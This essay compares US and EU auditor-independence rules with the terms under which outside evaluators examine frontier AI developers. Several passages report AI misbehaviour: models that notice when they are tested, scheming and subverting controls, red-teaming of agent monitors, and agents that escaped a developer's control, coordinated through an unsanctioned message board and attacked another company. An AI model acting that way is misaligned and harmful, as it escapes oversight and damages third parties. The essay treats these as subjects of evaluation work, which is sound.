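# Frontier AI evaluators measured against the independence rules for financial auditors

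## How financial audits and frontier AI evaluations work

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and states publicly whether they give a fair picture of the business. In a frontier AI evaluation, an organisation outside the company that built an AI model examines the model or the safety practices around it. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier developers, and the outside organisations as evaluators. Auditors and evaluators both depend on the cooperation of a company that has a stake in the result, and both report to people who cannot examine the accounts or the model themselves. Auditors in the United States work under binding rules, while evaluators mostly work on terms they negotiate with the developer for each engagement.

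### The financial audit

NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government study of AI accountability, describes financial auditing as a system in which a standard-setting body writes guidelines and an independent certified professional checks a business against them. The company's managers prepare and certify the financial statements. The auditor tests the managers' claims about the figures and the internal controls that produced them. This involves sampling transactions, confirming balances with banks and customers, and pressing managers to explain their estimates. The auditor then issues an opinion. A "clean" opinion means that the statements are fair in all material respects, where "material" means large enough to sway an investor's decision. The auditor can also qualify the opinion, issue an adverse one, or decline to give any.

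Shareholders, prospective shareholders and lenders all rely on that opinion, but the audited company pays for it. A large company has many thousands of shareholders, the group changes every trading day, and none of them has much reason to pay for an audit that the others could read for free. The company can pay once on behalf of them all, with money that is ultimately theirs. The drawback is that the auditor is paid by a client whose managers would nearly always prefer a clean opinion.

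The Texas energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron consulting work. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as the company came under investigation. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.) Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

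Public companies have been legally required to have audits since the 1930s. This requirement is still the first thing that makes it tolerable for companies to pay their own auditors, because a company unhappy with its auditor can look for another but cannot go without one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then required an audit committee, made up of board members independent of management, to hire, pay and oversee the auditor, so executives no longer choose who audits their figures. Cunningham, in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, notes that stock exchanges had already begun to require independent, financially literate audit committees after a 1999 report. Since the Act, these committees have met about twice as often as before.

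The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, sets the general test of auditor independence. An auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement, and a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts must also think so. Accountants call these requirements independence in fact and independence in appearance. The test includes appearance because outsiders can check an auditor's fees and shareholdings but not its state of mind. In applying the test, the SEC considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, makes the auditor check its own work, has it act as management, or makes it the client's advocate.

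The 2002 Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC, to oversee auditors. It registers the firms that audit public companies, writes the auditing standards, and punishes firms that don't meet them. It inspects the largest firms' work every year and other firms' work at least once every three years.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and transferred its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The following month Cunningham spoke in favour of two narrower bills. One would exempt more low-revenue companies from the audit of internal controls, and the other would clarify the independence rules for companies preparing to go public.

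Financial audits also do not always work. By Cunningham's figures, public companies corrected their past accounts 479 times in 2024, over a quarter more than in 2020 but far below the 2006 peak of 1,788. He concludes that the Act has not materially reduced errors, though the count is weak evidence for that because tougher auditors also find more errors to correct. He mainly criticizes the expensive audits of internal controls, and thinks that stronger audit committees and the rule that executives must certify their own accounts have probably done more good. Auditors defend the reforms as a whole. McCracken (2026), a partner at Deloitte, writes in *Independence as the Foundation for Trust in an Evolving Market* that assurance is most valuable when it is objective.

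### The evaluators

No comparable structure supports the organisations that examine AI models. Only a handful are prominent, and they differ in legal form and in how they earn money.

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff. Donations fund nearly all of its work. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. That is a large sum for a nonprofit of its size, though very small by the standards of frontier developers.

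Apollo Research focuses on what it calls scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people who train or use it. According to Apollo Research's *Our blog*, the organisation launched in May 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project, and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave, including in areas such as rogue agents, child safety and manipulation, and builds open tools that other researchers can use for the same purpose.

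The company Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Under the SEC's test of appearances, such an approach from a client would at least raise questions about the evaluator's independence.

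Two more evaluators work with Anthropic. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit whose tests include whether a model could help someone cause an outbreak of disease. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the listed consulting group Accenture, has by far the best-resourced parent of the six evaluators. It will try to provoke bad behaviour from models (known as red-teaming), assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intended, and test safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, whereas METR is a donor-funded watchdog.

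### Four kinds of engagement

"Third-party evaluation" covers at least four activities, which differ in how much the evaluator gets to see.

The oldest kind of evaluation is the test before release. A developer gives the evaluator access to a finished or nearly finished model, usually over the internet, and the evaluator measures what the model can do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final version, a "railfree" variant, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works toward an answer. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR began to run the model on a set of software tasks that it uses to estimate how long a task a model can complete. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published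 summary. The July 2026 entry in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes Apollo's tests of the same model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, with comparisons against recent OpenAI models and earlier versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such tests leave large gaps. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, so the worst failures could happen before any outsider has seen the model. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. Models can also increasingly tell when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

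A review of a company's own risk report is the engagement most like a financial audit. The developer states how dangerous it believes its models are, and the evaluator checks the reasoning and evidence, much as an auditor checks what managers have certified. In its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, METR drew on non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR could also compare Anthropic's claims with its own earlier measurements of Claude models. But such a review starts from the developer's account of the risks, and the reviewer also has to rely heavily on the developer for evidence.

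Evaluators also investigate incidents. In July 2026 several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control by hacking and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI and two outside research organisations published their findings on the same day in August. One of the outside accounts was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, a short time for three people to reconstruct such an episode. They were trying to understand how the agents had come to use an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack.

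The newest form is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, defines it by employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documentation. GovAI recommends that such assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. In practice, assessments called "embedded" vary widely in how much access evaluators get. At Anthropic, six METR employees have company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the narrower terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, which Transluce warns is not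 comparable to employee-like access.

Evaluators can test some models without the developer's involvement. METR has done this with Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The developers could not withhold permission or edit the results, but METR could use only what was publicly available.

### From the first tests to embedded assessments

Frontier AI evaluation is less than four years old. METR dates its first report, on GPT-4 and Claude, to 17 March 2023, when the group was still ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. It became a separate nonprofit that December.

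The 2024 essay *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found only one recent case in the public record of a developer giving an outside evaluator access before release. Google DeepMind had shared a model with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, but had not allowed it to train the model further. External evaluations became more frequent from August 2024. METR published reports in partnership with developers on GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet within three months, and on GPT-5 a year later. By November 2025, the practice was regular enough for OpenAI to describe its general approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*.

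Evaluators then began to examine the companies as well as their models. The review of Anthropic's sabotage report came out in October 2025. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents getting out of control inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot. Also in March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. That exercise was much like an embedded assessment on a small scale.

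The Hugging Face attack turned these experiments into a public issue. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators in the company, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same with employee-level access. Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September. A few days later OpenAI set out its own expectations of outside assessors in four priority areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). At the end of the month both developers signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

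METR's team was working inside Anthropic by 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

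OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations with very different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and the two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will start a six-week assessment in early December. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks that this last arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because an assessment written chiefly for the company cannot do for the public what an audit opinion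 does for investors.

Many safety researchers immediately told reporters that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. Both reactions seem fair, because evaluators had much deeper access in November 2026 than they ever had in 2024, but the developer still decided how much access to give them.

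### Five safeguards and one large difference

The rules that protect an auditor's independence fall under five headings, and each has a counterpart in the terms that evaluators work under:

- Pay: who pays the assessor, what the payment depends on, and who finds out about it.
- Scope: who decides what the assessor may examine, and what follows if the company holds something back.
- Publication: who decides what outsiders get to read, including any right of the company to remove passages or stop a report.
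- Rotation and personal ties: how long the same people may assess one company, and how soon they may go to work for it.
- Dismissal: what happens when the company ends the engagement or, in an evaluator's case, cuts off access to its models.

The biggest difference between the two jobs is the standards available to the assessor. An auditor applies accounting standards that a recognised body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has already written. Valuing a loan or deciding when a sale counts as revenue still takes plenty of judgement, but the auditor and client argue from the same rules. A PCAOB inspector can later review the files and determine whether the auditor followed the auditing standards.

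Evaluators have few settled methods. Even a routine measurement can depend heavily on the evaluator's choices, as METR cautioned about its GPT-5.6 Sol result. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

In its November study of Anthropic's research, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, as White (2026) summarised it for a British parliamentary committee on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. No standard defines how to measure either the speed-up or AI's share of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration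 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. Outsiders who doubt a company's accounts can at least ask whether they follow the standards, but those who doubt METR's estimate have to rely on METR's reasoning, the evidence Anthropic allowed it to print, and their own view of how free METR was to reach a different answer.

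## Four views on whether auditors' rules should apply

People in the field disagree about what should give readers reason to believe an evaluation when they cannot see the evidence behind it. Some want evaluators to follow the rules that bind financial auditors. Others think AI companies do not yet make claims precise enough to audit, so evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can and admit what they could not check. Evaluators that charge for their work tend to rely on contracts and professional norms. Some researchers would give the most sensitive testing to public bodies. Several of the people below hold more than one of these views.

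### Evaluators should follow auditors' rules

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for modelling AI evaluation on auditing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, heads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. His 47 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and GovAI, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

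One view is that openness alone cannot show the public whether a frontier developer is being careful, because many facts that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and most people could not interpret them anyway. On this view, the developer's own assurances are not enough either, given how poorly other industries have done when companies checked their own work. Financial auditors address the same problem by examining confidential material and publishing a conclusion that everyone else can rely on, but this works only if the auditor is independent of the company.

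Brundage and colleagues think current practice falls well short of this. Developers usually grant access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what gets published. Outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone softened or left out bad news.

The paper's remedies come largely from finance. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait for a set period. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, because a developer gains little by leaving a strict auditor if all auditors insist on the same access and the same right to publish.

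To enforce these rules, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Auditors who followed best practice would get some legal protection for work done in good faith. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. Their boards would receive the full text even if the public got only a summary or a redacted version.

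Without a law making audits compulsory, a developer that disliked these rules could refuse to be audited. The paper therefore considers other ways to create demand for audits. Governments could require them when buying AI systems, especially for defence and health care. They could also require the developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask for audits too.

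The blogger SE Gyges takes a harsher view. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) applies the accountant's independence test to METR and concludes that METR would probably fail. The essay appeared in mid-September 2026, shortly after Amodei promised to embed evaluators such as METR in Anthropic. Amodei had cited a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank to work alongside its employees.

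Gyges rejects that comparison, mainly because of METR's ties to Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally have a conflict of interest, and similar ties between the two firms' managers would also matter. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence, because it accepts free tokens worth a great deal and because some of its grants can be traced to a philanthropy whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

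Gyges also objects that METR is too small and has too little power. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and Gyges thinks an organisation of METR's size could not even record what they were doing, let alone check it. Anthropic can also remove METR whenever it likes, as METR's staff know, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor, which has legal authority. Gyges concedes that societies let some industries regulate themselves, but mostly where government control would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and video games. None of those industries claims, as Amodei does of AI, that its products might endanger human survival.

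Many of these points are hard to answer. Under the SEC's test of appearances, a reasonable investor might well doubt an auditor with METR's social ties. But Gyges holds METR to two different standards. A financial auditor cannot fine its client or send anyone to prison, and the client can replace it. If only legal power is enough, then auditors' rules would not be enough either, and the argument supports government supervision instead. The complaint about size is also weaker for a narrow assessment than for supervision of the whole company. Gyges also makes a much more modest suggestion, that METR could hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would require no change in the law and would cost little compared with METR's budget.

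A different objection is that client-paid auditing is a poor model to copy. Auditors' rules restrain a conflict of interest that exists only because the client pays. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict when they took fees from the banks that issued mortgage-backed securities, and they gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a board would assign agencies to issuers, but the SEC never set up such a system.

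Brundage and colleagues accept much of this objection. They discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay its auditor, and call for urgent work on other payment models. But the objection does not apply to all the rules borrowed from auditing. An evaluator funded by donations would not become more independent by charging the companies it evaluates, but it could still adopt auditors' rules on personal ties and submit to outside inspection.

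### Evaluators should publish evidence and state their limits

METR has disclaimed the role of auditor since at least 2024, when it said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It described its early work on those models as informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of this work, so METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders. Nobody had formally agreed to consider the results before releasing a model. METR had worked with earlier versions of GPT-4 rather than the one OpenAI released, and could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks).

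METR issued the disclaimer partly because some people believed that it officially oversaw all the leading AI companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming. This belief was wrong, and it was dangerous because people who think oversight already exists have less reason to demand it. METR's priority was to develop methods that governments, AI companies and other evaluators could use. It was also willing to carry out evaluations itself and wanted formal agreements for doing so.

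METR does far more assessment work now, but it still describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses any that remain in the reports they affect, an approach that fits this mission. Auditors often cannot resolve a conflict by disclosing it. If the partner in charge of an audit owns shares in the client, telling investors does not make the audit acceptable.

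*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) shows METR's approach in practice. The short review opens with reasons for caution. The reviewers had worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an arrangement that predated the deeper access announced that month, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that their conclusions had not changed while the company was reviewing the text. No auditor of a public company could accept a client's veto over its opinion. METR accepted one but disclosed it, leaving readers to judge how much the review was worth.

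Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because an auditor needs a definite claim to check. In her view, what companies say about the risk of losing control of their models is too general to confirm or disprove, and no company has published claims that cover all the important questions.

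The science behind such claims is also immature. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra argues that no one can confidently put a limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI systems that improve themselves might suddenly become far more powerful. An audit-style opinion would suggest more certainty than anyone has.

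She would therefore like outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they would not have to accept their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects such openness to help AI companies as well as the public. Companies find it socially and legally awkward to share details of their safety work with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's methods mainly from published material, which is currently rarely detailed enough to copy. Fuller evidence would also let outside scientists join the debate about safety standards. These scientists have as much to fear from a catastrophe as company employees do, but much less to gain from moving fast.

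Publication matters here mainly because it would let other experts judge the evaluators. A company would gain little from hiring a friendly evaluator if everyone could see how thin the investigation had been. Independence rules use an evaluator's fees and friendships to predict whether its judgement will be sound, whereas publication lets other people examine the judgement itself. Cotra thinks that in the long run the world will probably need shared technical standards across the industry and across borders, but that people need much better evidence before they can write them.

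The companies control most of the evidence. Cotra acknowledged that redactions and limited staff time rule out complete openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, explained its methods but omitted the prompts and code. Cotra still believed that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

METR's study of Anthropic's research, published six weeks later, was a harder case. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing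 what they concealed. Readers therefore have a fair idea of how much is missing, but they still have to decide whether to trust METR, which is the problem independence rules are meant to solve.

### Evaluators should be paid professionals

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents this as part of building a healthy evaluation industry, modelled on larger, older ones. Apollo accepts that other ways of paying for the work may become attractive once the field matures.

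There is a strong practical case for having developers pay for evaluation. Donors can support a few dozen researchers but may not be able to fund continuous scrutiny of several of the world's richest companies. If developers pay, funding can grow with the industry, and the cost falls on the companies that create the risk. A contract can also give an evaluator enforceable rights, which are better than favours. And if Gyges is right about METR's funding, donated money can come with awkward connections too.

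Apollo guards against bias with rules it wrote itself. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result. Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test. Anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation stays out of the evaluation, and Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research. These rules resemble those for auditors, but the SEC or the PCAOB can punish an auditor that breaks independence rules, whereas outsiders might never learn that Apollo had broken its own. For information security, by contrast, Apollo said in the post describing these rules that it was working toward formal certification under recognised standards.

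Apollo Research's 2025 norms on openness were almost the reverse of Cotra's. Every new project began at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wanted to share more had to justify it. Apollo pointed out that some of its research could be dangerous if misused. That is a reasonable concern for a group that studies how models deceive people, but the secrecy leaves outsiders more dependent on Apollo's good faith.

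By September 2026 Apollo Research was borrowing more from auditing, and it says many of its new principles build on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends assessments in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly on the result. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not influence the company's decisions.

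This design is a partial answer to Cotra. If the public claims of AI companies are too vague to check, a developer and an evaluator can agree on some better ones. In the pilot at OpenAI, according to the company's announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
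- Models have not attempted it while in use inside OpenAI.
- If a model did reason its way toward subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

These claims are much more specific than a general assurance that a model is safe, but the second and third are claims that something did not happen, and a search may find nothing because it was poorly done. An auditor can often confirm a bank balance by writing to the bank, whereas Apollo has no equally reliable way to confirm that a model has never tried to evade its controls. The reliability of a favourable result will therefore depend on the methods used to reach it.

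OpenAI also treats evaluation as professional work governed by contract. It offers to pay outside testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on their findings. Under the November 2026 agreements, each evaluator gets the resources its assessment requires, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible engineers.

The contracts also cover matters that law or professional standards would settle for an auditor. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo explaining that OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo had to negotiate this valuable protection, and OpenAI is free to offer the next evaluator weaker terms.

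In October 2026 Anthropic published a general standard saying that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. This is close to what regulators expect of auditors, except that the company being evaluated wrote the rule and decides who meets it. Any embedded evaluator would also find it difficult to meet a strict reading of the operational requirement, because the work requires the company's systems and staff.

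The history of accounting is a reason to be wary of relying on professional norms. Accountants had codes of ethics for decades before Enron, but Congress concluded in 2002 that the profession could not police itself. Evaluators may be under more pressure than accountants were. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and depends heavily on few of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that upset one could lose a large part of its income.

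### Public bodies should do the most sensitive work

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a paper from the AI, Ethics, and Society conference, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons in nine auditing regimes from other industries. They found that the best division of work between public and private auditors varied by industry. The case for using public bodies was stronger where the risks were high, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify.

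All of these conditions apply to frontier AI. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those requiring some access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public oversight, could test models from the outside and audit companies' governance and security. Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public staff for this, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

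A public body is attractive partly because it does not need the developer's repeat business. A legislature can also give it a right to enter the company and demand answers, so its access does not depend on staying on good terms with the developer. The body can handle classified information, which matters for tests involving biological weapons or cyberattacks, and with the right powers it can act on what it finds. Gyges's argument about bank supervisors also supports using a public body, although the essay is mainly an attack on Anthropic's choice of METR.

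The study predates the arrangements of 2026, in which private evaluators have obtained some of this sensitive access by agreement. Governments are therefore no longer the only ones who can get such access, if they ever were. But private evaluators depend on the company's continued consent, which a regulator with a legal right of entry would not need.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. They also want auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence. A government that sees AI as a source of national power may not welcome bad news about its leading companies.

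Public bodies already rely on private expertise. METR has a paid contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute is both a partner and a funder of METR. Public evaluators are also not guaranteed access to models. When Google DeepMind would not let the British institute train a model further, the institute had no legal power to insist. The case for public evaluation therefore depends heavily on whether legislatures are willing to provide such powers, and enough money to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company.

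### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether payment or access puts more pressure on an evaluator. Many of the rules for auditors concern money, because fees are an auditor's strongest tie to its client. METR's experience suggests that access can also put pressure on an evaluator. METR refuses even donations from employees of frontier developers, but it acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced its pilot with four companies in early 2026. It offered participants a way to leave the pilot silently and was fairly reluctant to contest redactions.

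Neither decision involved a fee, so a ban on fees would not have changed them, though a legal right of access might have. This is only one evaluator's account of itself, and it does not show that payment is harmless. An evaluator in Apollo's position may feel pressure over both income and access, since the same company supplies them. But the account suggests that rules copied from auditing would miss an important source of influence unless they also covered access.

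The second disagreement is about whether openness can replace rules on independence. Openness can do much to replace them when an evaluator can publish its evidence, as Cotra believes METR largely did after the Hugging Face attack. It does much less when the company removes most of the important evidence. Readers also cannot learn about a test the evaluator chose not to run, or an objection it chose not to press, unless the evaluator volunteers the information. METR did so for its pilot, but a less scrupulous evaluator would have kept quiet. The more a report depends on unpublished evidence and private decisions, the more its readers need to know about the evaluator's ties to the company.

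People also disagree about whether rules would help before evaluators have settled on their methods. Cotra's argument is strong against some rules. A PCAOB-style inspector would have little basis for judging evaluations while experts still disagree about what good work looks like, and a standard form of opinion might give shaky findings undeserved authority. But nobody needs an agreed measure of AI risk to require evaluators to disclose their funding or to stand aside when a close friend runs the team under review.

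Congress required independent audits before accounting standards were complete. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling shares to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The accounting profession's first standard-setting committee began issuing regular bulletins only in 1939, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board dates from 1973. The parallel with AI evaluation is imperfect, because accountants in 1933 could draw on centuries of bookkeeping, while AI evaluators have only a few years of practice.

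The better argument for delay is that there are so few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list the need for more auditors among the most urgent challenges. Many people with the right skills have worked at AI companies or have friends there, so a strict ban on such ties could disqualify much of the field just as developers are beginning to give evaluators access. GovAI recommended in September 2026 that developers start hosting embedded assessments immediately, with clear procedures for escalating concerns, and treated its proposals as a first step. Under that approach, disclosure rules could come first because they exclude nobody, and bans could follow once there are enough evaluators to replace those they exclude.

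## Who pays the evaluator and who is told

A listed company in the United States has to publish what it paid its auditor. No comparable rule requires a frontier developer to publish what it pays an evaluator, and contract terms that OpenAI has released would stop an evaluator from publishing the figure. Several evaluators have written their own funding policies, but these vary widely and give little idea of what free model access is worth.

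### The rules on auditors' fees

The SEC began to require companies to disclose their auditors' fees in 2001 and settled on the present format in 2003. The figures appear in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting. They cover the last two financial years, under four headings:

- Audit fees, for the annual audit and quarterly reviews.
- Audit-related fees, for neighbouring work such as auditing the company's pension plan.
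- Tax fees, for preparing returns and giving tax advice.
- All other fees.

The company must also describe what it bought under the last three headings. The breakdown by heading is the most useful part of the disclosure. In Enron's case, a single total would have hidden that Andersen earned more from other work than from the audit.

Disclosure leaves shareholders to judge a fee for themselves, but US rules also ban some fees outright. An auditor may not charge an audit client a contingent fee, meaning one that depends on the result of the work, for any service. The auditor therefore cannot charge extra for a clean opinion or take a share of the tax it saves a client.

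The Sarbanes-Oxley Act names eight kinds of work that auditors may not sell to the companies they audit. They include bookkeeping, valuing assets, recruiting managers and designing the systems that produce the financial figures. In most of these cases the auditor would be checking its own work or doing the managers' job. The company's audit committee must approve any other service, including tax advice, before the auditor starts, with a narrow exception for minor work that the company did not at first recognise as a non-audit service.

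The European Union has its own list of banned services and caps the fees for the rest. The cap applies to auditors of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Once an auditor has sold such a client permitted non-audit services for three consecutive years, its fees for those services in the following year may not exceed 70% of the average annual audit fee over the three years. A company whose audits cost an average of €1 million a year could then buy at most €700,000 of other work from its auditor.

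Even a proper fee can threaten an auditor's independence if the auditor depends too heavily on it. EU law therefore also has rules for audit firms that earn a large share of their fees from one client. If one public-interest client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees in each of three consecutive years, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss how to address the threat to its independence. The committee must consider asking another auditor to review the work before the audit opinion is issued. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years.

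The international code of ethics for accountants, which many countries have adopted in some form, uses the same percentage but requires action sooner. After two years above 15%, the firm must consider an outside review of its work before it issues an opinion. The dependence must be disclosed publicly, and after five years the firm must normally give up the client. The threshold is a convention, and nobody has shown that an auditor's judgement fails at 15% but not at 14%. Its advantage is that anyone who knows the client's fees and the firm's total fees can apply it.

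### What studies of auditors' fees found

Academics had very little data on US auditors' fees until the first disclosures came out in 2001. They then tested the suspicion behind the new rules, that an auditor who also sells consulting goes easier on the client, and got conflicting results.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, used about 3,000 of the first proxy statements to test whether auditors' fees were related to signs that managers had manipulated reported profits. Companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors had larger "discretionary accruals", the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates and that a statistical model of the business cannot explain. They were also more likely to beat analysts' forecasts narrowly. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer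 signs of manipulation.

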